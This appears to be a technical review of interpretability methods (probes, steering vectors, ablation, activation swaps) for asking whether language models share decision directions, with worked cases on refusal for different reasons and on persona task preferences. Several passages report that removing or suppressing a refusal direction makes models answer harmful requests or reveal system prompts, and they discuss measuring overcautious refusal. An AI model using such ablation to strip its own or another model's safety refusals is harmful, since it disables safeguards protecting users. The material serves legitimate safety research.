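Probing worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ changed the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. The best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond as the permitted side effect varied over a sixteen-fold range.

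They then repeated the comparison at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59, the best range for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the best range for probing, and in 55 of those the two ranges did not overlap. The one exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered truthfulness.

The results for sentiment depended on the prompts used to compute the vectors. When the vectors came from the first 120 words of each review, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ steered 76% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions steered better than either. But the steering prompts contained only 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the vectors from the steering prompts themselves, the figure fell to between 22% and 54%, and most of the advantage of intermediate directions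 disappeared. A study that compares conditions should compute each condition's vector on the kind of prompt that vector will steer.

They also predicted the steering curve from geometry. If later layers respond only to movement along the mean difference, the effect of $w_\lambda$ relative to that of the mean difference should be

$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_\delta}\cos(w_\lambda,\delta)$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_\delta$ are the strengths at which the two vectors reach the permitted side effect. Near the probe end, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness in Qwen, this predicts a relative effect of 0.33 at $\lambda=\tau$, and the measured value was 0.25. Across the 14 directions, predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in all six combinations of model and concept.

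Using the formula means assuming that $u$ is parallel to $\delta$, and its predictions are sometimes wrong. For truthfulness in Gemma, it also predicts 0.33, but the measured value was 0.64. In the two-dimensional example, it predicts 0.78 for both probes at equal strength, while their true effects are 0.47 and 1.09. The mean difference is therefore a better default for steering than a probe's weights, but it isn't a measurement of $u$.

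This study has limited bearing on probes of decisions because its vectors come from a formula instead of a trained classifier and its labels describe texts. A third concept in the same study is closer to a decision. Its labels recorded whether any of a model's six answers to a factual question was correct, and when none was, the model had usually declined to answer. On questions where the model had been giving inconsistent wrong answers, the best probe raised the rate of declining 73% to 100% as much as the mean difference did. We would expect this if labels from behaviour bring $w$ closer to $u$. But the procedure also chose larger penalties for this concept, up to $32\tau$, which by themselves turn the probe towards the mean difference.

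### Readable directions that do and don't steer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied whether models settle on an answer before writing their reasoning. They gave five Gemma and Qwen models four kinds of two-choice question. To get a vector, they took the average activation at the last token before the reasoning for questions the model later answered "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". They randomly assigned the option letters to "yes" and "no", so the vector couldn't simply record the letter. On most tasks, the vector predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9. It did worst on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

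They then added the vector at every token of the reasoning and, as a control, added random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to it. The mean-difference vector flipped more answers than the control for every model and task, which is evidence that later computation responds to this direction in particular. However, the orthogonal vectors also flipped many answers, and their flip rate tended to level off near 50%. A model that could no longer reason and guessed between two options would also change about half its answers, so a flip rate of 40% is weak evidence without a control.

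The control wasn't perfectly matched, because the steered questions were all ones the model had originally answered correctly, while the control used 50 questions whether or not the model had got them right. The content of the reasoning is some further evidence against general damage. For example, after being steered towards "yes" on a sports question, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its answer.

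Steering in both directions helps separate damage from a directional effect. Suppose a model refuses 70% of a set of prompts, and the researcher finds that adding $v$ raises this to 80% while subtracting it lowers it to 40%. Taking the difference between the last two rates cancels damage that pushes refusals towards 50% regardless of sign, so half the difference, 20 percentage points, estimates the directional effect. The same calculation for random vectors should average about zero.

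Two other studies found directions that probes could read but that didn't reliably steer the model. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with three million parameters to search for arithmetic expressions that reach a target number. By the end of the reasoning, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Within a single arithmetic step, vectors from neighbouring token positions were also very similar in the model's attention heads. Yet steering those heads didn't consistently improve the answers. In tests on 256 problems, steering with mean differences corrected at most five answers while spoiling four, and applying probe vectors to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely did little better.

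*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar null result for Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including probe weights, mean differences and adapters trained for the purpose, but none consistently improved success on new questions. One adapter raised its reward in training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

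The model's four passes also seem to share a readable direction. In a separate task, ranking finished answers, a probe trained on the fourth pass worked about as well on the first pass as a probe trained on that pass, at two of the three layers tested. The steering experiments used directions from other probes, so they don't establish that this shared direction has no effect, and their evaluations were small. Kirin tested whether steering failed because the interventions couldn't reach the directions that matter. It found no support for this geometric explanation, but the test included only eight correct branches.

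In both studies, steering changed the models' outputs but did not reliably improve them. The distinction matters because correctness isn't something a model decides. A probe may predict correctness by detecting that a question is easy, and steering can't make a hard question easy. Kirin found some support for this explanation. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities and simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as activations did. However, between two answers to the same question, the probe still ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time. These null results are good reason not to infer that a model uses a direction just because a probe can read it. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because a model can refuse whether or not refusal is appropriate.

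### The cosine between steering vectors

Comparing vectors that have already proved effective at steering avoids relying on probe vectors, which may be unreliable guides to what later layers use, but the cosine between steering vectors is still weak evidence about whether they share a decision direction. Suppose the output depends only on a vector's component along a unit vector $u$. If two unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with $u$ and their remaining parts are orthogonal, they change the output equally, but their cosine with each other is only $0.3^2=0.09$. Two vectors can also have a high cosine when only one of them affects the output. With $u=(1,0)$, the vector $(0.6,0.8)$ has an effect of 0.6 and the vector $(0,1)$ has none, although their cosine is 0.8.

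Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of training prompt on 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For the same behaviour, the prompt types gave vectors with low cosine similarity but similar overall performance, and datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type tended to be easy with the others. A component shared by all the vectors, alongside larger prompt-specific components, would explain this. Braun found cosines within a single dataset more useful, because steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions.

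Two vectors can have a similar effect even when their cosine is negative. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on unrelated text, and used it to transfer steering vectors between models. Qwen's vector for unanswerable questions, once mapped into Gemma, had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own. Steering with the transferred vector still made Gemma decline 7 percentage points more of the questions it had been answering wrongly and inconsistently. Gemma's own vector produced an increase of 18 points, and a random vector with the same side effect produced an increase of 1.

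The three-vector account shows how this could happen. With $\delta=(1,0)$ and $u=(1,0.5)$, the unit vector $(-0.36,0.93)$ points partly against the mean difference, but its effect on the output is still positive, at $-0.36+0.47=0.11$. The researchers didn't test the carried vector with its sign reversed, so some of the 7 points may come from a disturbance that the reversed vector would also cause.

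The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* seem to show the reverse pattern. Each vector is the average activation for prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average for prompts without examples. Cases with a cosine above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 0.40 occurred at rates of 34.9% to 77.6% across six models.

Many of these vectors also performed poorly on the templates they came from, so their low accuracy isn't a failure of transfer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for producing synonyms had an average accuracy of 0.357 on their own templates and 0.316 on others. Both are below the threshold, but the loss in transfer was only 0.041. Steering worked at all on nine tasks in this model, and the average loss was below 0.1 on eight of them. Across the six models, vectors that worked better on their own templates also transferred better, with correlations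 between 0.80 and 0.93. A fixed accuracy threshold therefore doesn't distinguish vectors that never worked from vectors that stopped working in a new context.

The researchers also found that effective steering vectors needn't contain the answer they produce. In the same Llama model, steering at an early layer raised accuracy on capital cities to 0.88. They then applied the model's output layer to its unsteered intermediate activations, a method called the logit lens. The correct capital appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens for at most 5.6% of the questions at any layer. Steering succeeded where the logit lens failed in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. A more flexible neural-network probe recovered the answer in five of those ten. The vectors seem to start a computation that later layers complete.

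A refusal vector could work by making a request seem more harmful to the model rather than by representing the refusal itself. If condition A's vector does this, it could cause refusals in condition B even when the model uses different components in the two conditions to turn perceived harm into refusal. A researcher can check for this by measuring whether steering with the vector also raises the score of a separate harmfulness probe at later layers.

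### Steering one condition with the other's vector

The most direct steering test of a shared direction uses A's vector in B and compares its effect with that of B's own vector.

1. Compute the mean difference in each condition on half of the prompts, and keep the other half for steering. Use the same layer and token positions in both.
2. Steer A with its own vector. If this fails, a failure in B would say nothing about sharing.
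3. Steer B with B's vector at several strengths and with both signs. Record the change in the log-odds of refusal.
4. Steer the same prompts in B with A's vector.
5. Repeat with random vectors, with vectors orthogonal to B's, and with a vector for the answer word.
6. Compare all the effects at equal vector length, and again at an equal side effect measured on unrelated text in condition B.

The effect of A's vector in B should be compared with the effect of B's own vector in B, since both start from the same refusal rate. Comparing it with the effect of A's vector in A would confuse how well the vector transfers with how often the model refused before steering. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal in both conditions. If the model initially refuses 50% of prompts in A and 95% in B, the rates rise to 73% and 98%. The increase is smaller in B only because the model already refused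 most prompts there.

The strength has to be chosen carefully because mean differences can have different lengths in the two conditions. Researchers commonly use unit vectors and set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, but equal fractions can still disturb the model by different amounts. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, a strength of 0.1 times the activation's length caused a side effect about 100 times as large in Gemma as in the other two models. For small pushes, the side effect grows with the square of the strength, so measuring it at a few strengths is enough to estimate where each vector reaches the limit.

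Random vectors drawn uniformly from all directions are as weak a control here as they were in the comparison of cosines. Making them exactly orthogonal to both conditions' vectors changes little, because they are almost orthogonal already. A stricter control is to reverse a randomly chosen half of the pairs and then compute the mean difference.

The part of A's vector that B's vector lacks also deserves a separate test. If the unit vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$ have cosine $c$, then

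$$v_A=c\,v_B+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;r$$

where $r$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $v_B$. The effect of A's vector therefore splits into two parts:

$$u\cdot v_A=c\,(u\cdot v_B)+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,(u\cdot r)$$

For the two probes in the toy example, the cosine is $c=0.22$, and the effects are 0.47 for A's vector and 1.09 for B's. The shared component contributes $0.22\times1.09=0.24$ of A's effect, and the orthogonal remainder $r$ contributes the other 0.23. A's vector is therefore 43% as effective as B's, about twice what their cosine suggests. Steering with $r$ alone would show that later layers in B also respond to the part that seemed specific to A.

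Good probe transfer doesn't guarantee good steering transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps to carry vectors between models, probes for truth and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. Mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target vector's steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a lower percentage than the corresponding probe kept. However, the two percentages measure different things, and some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than the unrelated text they were learned from. Comparing conditions within one model doesn't require such a map, and a later section examines steering across personas.

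If A's vector works as well in B as B's own vector does, later layers in B respond to the direction that separates the decisions in A. But they might not use that direction for ordinary decisions in B, as with $(0,1)$ in the toy example's table, and ablation tests whether they do.

### Ablating the direction

To run the test across conditions, the researcher ablates A's vector while the model processes prompts from B, then compares the drop in refusals with the drop from ablating B's own vector. If ablating A's vector reduces refusals, that is evidence that the component along it matters to the model's normal decisions on B's prompts.

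The usual formula sets the component along $v$ to zero, which may be far from any value it normally takes. Suppose the component averages 7 on refused prompts and 5 on answered ones, and the model refuses when it exceeds 6. Setting it to zero would make the model answer everything, but so would strong steering towards answering, such as subtracting 7 from the component on every prompt. Setting the component to 6, halfway between the averages, removes the difference along $v$ between refused and answered prompts without this large shift.

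A random direction is again a weak control, because in 4,096 dimensions it typically carries about 1/4,096 of the variance. Removing it would hardly disturb the model, even if removing any direction with as much variance as $v$ would cause a lot of general damage. A fairer control is a direction orthogonal to $v$ with about the same variance.

Ablation can also fail to change behaviour when the model does use the direction. Suppose two coordinates encode the decision, as $(1,1)$ for refusing and $(-1,-1)$ for answering. Later layers add the coordinates, and the model refuses when the sum is positive. Ablating the first coordinate halves the sum, from ±2 to ±1, but every decision stays the same. The change would appear in the log-odds of refusal but not in the refusal rate. Later layers may also rebuild the missing component from information at other tokens. To limit this, researchers often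 ablate a direction at every layer and token, but then a drop in refusals doesn't show where the model uses it.

### Swapping the decision between runs

A swap moves the component along $v$ from one run of the model to another. Geiger and colleagues developed tests of this kind, called interchange interventions. If $h_s$ is the activation from a refused prompt and $h_t$ the activation from an answered one, the researcher replaces $h_t$ with

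$$h_t'=h_t+\left[v\cdot(h_s-h_t)\right]v$$

and lets the run continue. If the model now refuses the second prompt, the component was enough to carry the decision between them. On average, the output changes by $(v\cdot\delta)(u\cdot v)$, the same amount that ablation removes from the gap. In the toy example, swapping along the mean difference therefore transfers the whole effect of the decision, while swapping along A's probe transfers 37% of it.

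The main advantage of patching over steering is that the researcher doesn't have to choose a multiplier, because the inserted component has a value that the model produced. The rest of the activation still comes from the other prompt, however, so the combination may be one that the model never produces.

To test for a shared direction, the researcher can swap components along A's vector between refused and answered prompts within B. A more demanding test inserts the component from a run in A into a run in B, after correcting for any constant shift between the conditions. In the earlier persona example, scores averaged 2 for refused prompts and −2 for answered prompts in A, and 6 and 2 in B. Without the correction, inserting A's average refused value into an answered run in B with the average score replaces 2 with 2 and changes nothing. The correction measures each value from the midpoint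 of its own condition, which is 0 in A and 4 in B. A's refused value is 2 above its midpoint, so the inserted value becomes 6, the average for refused prompts in B.

Makelov and colleagues objected that a successful swap can create a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes their finding as steering through "dormant pathways", disconnected from where the information appears to be. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for refused prompts and −1 for answered ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed, so $u=(0,1)$. The activation therefore plays no part in the decision.

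Now suppose we swap along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, replacing the component in an answered run, $(-1,0)$, with the component from a refused run, $(1,0)$. The activation becomes $(0,1)$, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The swap turned a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which determines the output. Swapping along either coordinate alone leaves the output at 0. Where the next operation is a known matrix, this suggests splitting $v$ into the part that the matrix maps to zero and the part that affects its output, then repeating the swap with only the second part. If the effect disappears, the original swap probably worked by using a difference in the first part to change the second.

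In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the criterion for such an illusion is too broad, because it would also reject explanations that seem intuitively correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply weakens the case for dismissing every successful swap that fails the check. But the two-coordinate example still shows that a successful swap alone doesn't prove the model normally uses the direction.

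The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the vector that makes swaps succeed, because the search favors any vector that combines the two coordinates. A probe's weight vector can also combine them by accident. If both coordinates carry equal noise with a correlation of 0.8, the Fisher probe is again proportional to $(1,-0.8)$. Swapping along the probe changes the output by about −0.98, away from refusal, even though no decision passes through this activation. The mean difference lies entirely along the first coordinate, and swapping along the mean difference correctly has no effect.

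## Worked case: refusals for different reasons

A language model might decline to give someone's phone number because the person doesn't exist, or because sharing it would invade their privacy. The two replies can look alike, but the model may reach them through one shared decision or two separate ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions in 14 languages are roughly parallel, and that a direction computed in one safety-trained language also affects refusal in the others. Both teams contrasted harmful requests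 with harmless ones, so their results don't show whether the same direction covers refusals for other reasons.

### Matched quadruples

Son and colleagues compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, using 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in one set ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress and the office that manages the user's building. The model should decline the first because no answer exists and the second for privacy, and it should answer the other two. Each refused prompt has its own control on the same topic, with nearly the same wording.

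To see what this design removes, let $r$ be the effect of refusing on the activation, $k$ and $s$ the effects of the two reasons, and $q$ any other difference between refused prompts and controls that both pairs share. Subtracting the controls cancels the topic and the template, which leaves the mean differences

$$\delta_K = r + k + q, \qquad \delta_S = r + s + q$$

Like a shared answer word, $q$ can raise the cosine even if the two reasons share no decision direction. For example, if there is no refusal term, $q$, $k$ and $s$ are orthogonal, and $q$ is about 1.7 times as long as each of $k$ and $s$, the cosine is 0.75.

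In the phone-number example, both refused prompts ask about a named individual and both controls ask about an institution. Other sets probably share this pattern, because Son and colleagues told the model that wrote the controls to prefer public institutions for both kinds. The opening words of the reply could also contribute to $q$, since the activations come from the last token of the prompt. In the final layer, the direction common to both reasons favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure".

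Son and colleagues checked for the influence of shared templates by comparing the activations themselves. At every layer of all six models, the two refused prompts were less similar to each other than the two controls were, so the template alone is unlikely to explain the similarity of the refused prompts. The comparison doesn't rule out $q$, which concerns how refused prompts differ from controls.

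Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls, which reduced 269 sets to 213. The labels in the remaining sets match the models' behaviour, but refusal always coincides with the feature of the prompt that triggers it. The 56 rejected sets could help separate the two, because a model may answer a prompt meant to be refused, for instance by inventing a phone number for a fictional character. Comparing such prompts with similar ones that the same model refuses would come closer to isolating the decision.

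### The cosine and its two parts

The six models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a copy of each that Son and colleagues trained further on both kinds of refusal. The cosine between the two mean differences was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. Choosing the layer this way biases the result upward, though probably not by much, because the cosine rose steadily with depth and stayed high after its peak. Two newer models reached 0.72 and 0.78, and a second dataset of 125 matched examples gave 0.76 in one of them.

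The study's permutation test doesn't provide a chance level for these values. It randomly swaps the labels "knowledge" and "safety" within each set and recomputes the cosine. After the swaps, each average contains about equal parts of both kinds of refusal, so the two averages would have a cosine close to 1 even if the original directions were orthogonal. A test for alignment would instead swap refused prompts with their controls in a random half of the sets, independently for each reason.

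Son and colleagues also split each mean difference into a common part and a type-specific part. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two mean differences scaled to length 1, with cosine $c$. The common direction is their bisector, $(a+b)/\|a+b\|$. By the formula given earlier for a joint probe, the component of $a$ along it is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, and the remainder has length $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. As the cosine rises from 0.699 to 0.794, the common part rises from 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part falls from 0.39 to 0.32. These values match the paper's, so the split adds no evidence beyond the cosine. It also makes the overlap look larger than it is, since even two orthogonal directions have a common part of 0.71.

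The two specific parts are exact opposites, $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$. This affects the evidence for the paper's main theory, that the model first commits to refusing and only later specifies why. Son and colleagues took the knowledge-specific part from the final layer and measured each layer's two mean differences along it. Both stayed near zero through most of the network, then moved in opposite directions in the last layers. But the opposite signs in the final layer follow from the construction, and the small values in early layers could arise because directions rotate between layers. Son and colleagues repeated the analysis with reference directions from other layers and still found the largest gaps in late layers. However, they didn't scale the mean differences to equal length at each layer, and activations usually grow longer with depth, so the late gap may partly reflect that growth.

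### Why transfer was uneven

Son and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes to separate refused prompts from controls for one refusal reason, then tested them on the other. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models.

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusals | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

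Transfer from safety to knowledge was better than transfer from knowledge to safety by 0.22 to 0.27 in every model. The same asymmetry appeared in the newer models, in the second dataset, and when the team reversed the order of the extra training.

Part of the gap arises because one target is harder to classify than the other. In the original Llama model, the safety probe reached 0.85 on knowledge refusals and the knowledge probe reached 0.59 on safety refusals, a gap of 0.26. Each probe reached 0.95 (knowledge) or 0.82 (safety) on the type of refusal it was trained on, so safety refusals were harder to classify even with their own probe. That difference of 0.13 is half the gap. Across the six models, this share ranges from about a third to two thirds.

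A misplaced threshold might explain much of the rest, because these figures are accuracies, which depend on the threshold. Suppose each class has normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. If the knowledge probe's threshold is midway between the average scores of the two safety classes, an accuracy of 0.59 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. If the averages are as far apart as the safety probe's accuracy of 0.82 implies, a threshold 1.8 standard deviations from the midpoint also gives an accuracy of 0.59, but the AUROC is 0.90.

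Such a shift is plausible here. The knowledge probe learned to separate invented targets from well-known ones, and a neighbour and a building's management office are both obscure. The probe might therefore classify nearly all the safety prompts as refusals, including the controls. Computing the AUROC from the saved scores would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, but the bisector can't support this because it makes the same angle with both directions. Any remaining asymmetry in the AUROC may arise only because the knowledge probe relies on a strong cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that doesn't help with safety prompts.

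### Steering with each reason's direction

In section 4.4, Son and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They added each mean difference, scaled to length 1, while the further-trained models processed control prompts, which these models normally answer. In Llama, both directions greatly increased refusals of both kinds of control prompt. The increase was moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Tests with random vectors indicated that the increases depended on which direction was added.

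The Llama result is the study's best evidence for a shared direction, because each reason's vector also worked on the other reason's controls. Gemma may have responded weakly because the vectors were applied at too low a strength. Son and colleagues used strengths of up to 20, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 for the original Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for the original Llama-3-8B.

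It is less clear whether the vectors changed a decision. Son and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "unfortunately". A vector that only made these phrases more likely would also score well on this measure.

They also steered with the type-specific parts. In the matched pair of prompts they show, steering with the knowledge part led the model to attribute its refusal to a lack of information, and steering with the safety part led it to cite safety. Because the two parts are opposites, this tests one axis in both directions. A single pair is only an illustration, although other studies have measured the same effect on wording.

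### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of request that a model should not simply fulfil. Each direction is the average activation for 32 prompts in the category minus the average for 32 ordinary prompts. The table gives some of the cosines between these directions in Gemma-2-9B.

| Categories | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
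| Requests beyond the model's abilities and requests with no determinate answer | 0.80 |
| Help with crimes and requests with no determinate answer | 0.57 |
| Help with crimes and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| Incomplete requests and XSTest, a test of overcautious refusal | −0.06 |

Joad and colleagues call values of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, and the median of all 55 pairs is 0.57. The categories form two clusters, one for harmful or policy-violating content and one for requests the model can't fulfil or understand.

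Sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosines between categories, because directions from repeated samples of one category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Some of these samples probably overlapped, since the smallest category had only 47 suitable prompts, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. The higher cosines between categories need more caution because all the categories except XSTest used the same pool of ordinary prompts, which makes their directions more similar. The study of moral foundations found the same effect with neutral text.

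Another comparison in the same paper suggests that such directions capture the kind of request as well as the decision. Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Their standard direction runs from harmless prompts that the model answers to harmful prompts that it refuses. They compared it with the direction from answered to refused prompts within each category. The cosine was 0.47 for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts it was only 0.10, although repeated estimates of the harmless-prompt direction had an average cosine of 0.77 with each other. If the standard direction represented only the decision to refuse, its cosines with both directions should have been much higher.

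Despite the low cosines, Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the 11 directions gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. They tested three models on 100 prompts of each kind, half of which the unsteered models refused. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 90% of each kind. The clearest exception was steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests, which left refusals at 50% and 47%.

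At these strengths, a similar trade-off is almost inevitable, because any vector that makes a model refuse nearly everything gives the same result. The directions differed more under weaker steering. At a strength of 30, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts and 38% to 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. A better comparison would adjust the strength of each direction until the models refused, say, 75% of harmful prompts, and then compare how many harmless ones they refused.

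### How different directions can have the same effect

As in the earlier steering examples, dissimilar directions can have the same effect on refusal if each has a positive component along the unit vector $u$ that later layers read. Even the two directions with a cosine of −0.06 could meet this condition. If $u$ lies along their bisector, each has a component of $\sqrt{(1-0.06)/2}\approx0.69$ along it, so each needs only about 1.5 times the strength of $u$ to have the same effect. The rest of each vector could then affect what the model writes without affecting whether it refuses.

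Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for shared and category-specific parts. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, each with its own direction. For every category, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. They interpret these features as a shared core and the others as specific to a topic or style of refusal.

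The size of this core may be misleading. The autoencoder activates only about 91 features at a time, according to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), which used one for the same model. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on refused prompts, features tied at zero would fill the rest of each list. Software that breaks ties in a fixed order could then put the same irrelevant features in every list.

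Steering provides better evidence that the highest-ranked features matter. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten features for each category, and strong steering along these averages increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in Gemma. Random sets of features had much weaker effects. It is harder to tell what the individual features represent. One received the label "missing-input/external-content requests" when the annotating model saw examples from all the datasets, but "malware and doxxing requests" when it saw only prompts about crimes. (Doxxing means publishing someone's private information.)

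### Changing the wording of a refusal

Joad and colleagues also used a language model to classify the explanations in steered refusals. All the test prompts were harmful, and the unsteered model already refused them. In Gemma, steering with the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities still produced refusals that cited the model's limits every time. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear, and the directions for harmful content mostly produced explanations about safety. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen.

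Khindkar and Povarova measured the change in wording more directly. They asked Gemma-2-9B to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation. Gemma normally refuses this request by describing itself as a language model. When they added the mean difference vector between harmful and neutral prompts, Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but the frequency of terms from a list of safety-related words and phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave 1.1 to 2.2. The list included phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase came from stock refusal phrases rather than more talk of harm.

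The reverse test used the mean difference between questions about the model itself and neutral prompts. When Khindkar and Povarova added this direction to harmful requests, phrases such as "language model" rose from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. They conclude that the harm direction carries much more information about wording than this one does. But the harm direction's effect was only about three times as large in absolute terms (7.8 extra terms against 2.5) and was smaller in relative terms (a fourfold increase against a thirteenfold one). The two word lists also differ in length and content, so the asymmetry may depend on the measure.

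The cosine of 0.25 that Khindkar and Povarova report between the two directions is also weak evidence of separate representations. They trained the linear classifiers behind it on ten prompts per category, in a 3,584-dimensional space. The harm classifier's weight vector had a cosine of only 0.68 with the mean difference from the same prompts. They acknowledge that ten prompts per category are too few to determine the classifier, and they steered with mean differences instead.

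### Evidence from weakening refusal

If refusals for different reasons depend on separate parts of the activation, disrupting one part should leave refusals that depend on the others mostly intact. Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety direction from Gemma eliminated most refusals of harmful requests, but 34% to 45% of refusals in categories such as incomplete requests remained. This suggests that some refusals don't depend on that direction alone.

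Joad and colleagues' tests with each category's own direction are less informative. In Gemma, removing any one of the four directions for requests that the model can't fulfil or understand stopped fewer than 5% of refusals, even within that cluster. Since these directions have so little effect on their own kind of refusal, their failure to stop other kinds doesn't show that those kinds are separate. The main text also states that a direction computed from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a common component. But their appendix lists those figures under other directions. Five versions of the all-category direction, each computed from a different random sample, stopped an average of 35% to 46% of refusals across the three models.

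Khindkar and Povarova found a more selective effect. Suppressing features associated with harmful requests reduced Gemma's refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to discuss its instructions at 100%. Suppressing features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. However, these rates come from phrase matching. When a language model classified the replies to questions about Gemma's instructions, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40%, but evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%. Only 10% of replies neither refused nor evaded the question, so most of the measured change was in how Gemma declined.

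## Worked case: choosing tasks and calling tools

The refusal studies used different prompts for each reason. If both conditions use the same prompts, the model's decisions in one may be correlated with its decisions in the other, and a probe can then transfer even if it detects nothing that the conditions share. This label correlation is easy to compute and affects how to interpret two studies from May 2026. In one, probes for different personas have low cosine similarity but transfer better than the label correlations would predict. In the other, two probes are nearly orthogonal, but their labels were also only weakly correlated.

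### One model, seven sets of preferences

Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and to complete the one it chose. From many such choices among 6,000 tasks, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer. They then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. Because utilities are not binary labels, they measured performance by the correlation between the probe's scores and the utilities, which was about 0.87 for tasks outside the training set.

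They repeated the procedure under six persona prompts: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI named Aura that believes it has experiences, and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. The default Assistant, which has no persona prompt, is the seventh condition. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's. Yet the Assistant's probe, run on activations from the evil persona, gave scores that correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's own utilities.

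### The correlation that transfer has to beat

Suppose that the Assistant's probe recovers the Assistant's utilities $u_A$ whichever persona is active. In standardised units, its score is $s = r\,u_A + e$, where $r$ is its correlation with $u_A$ and $e$ is an error unrelated to either persona's utilities. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the utilities of A and B, the probe's correlation with B's utilities is

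$$\text{corr}(s, u_B) = r\rho$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $\rho = 0.5$, transfer would be 0.44 even though the probe encodes nothing about persona B. For the evil persona, the same calculation gives $0.87 \times (-0.146)$, or about −0.13. The observed +0.243 has the opposite sign, so the probe must be responding to something other than the Assistant's preferences.

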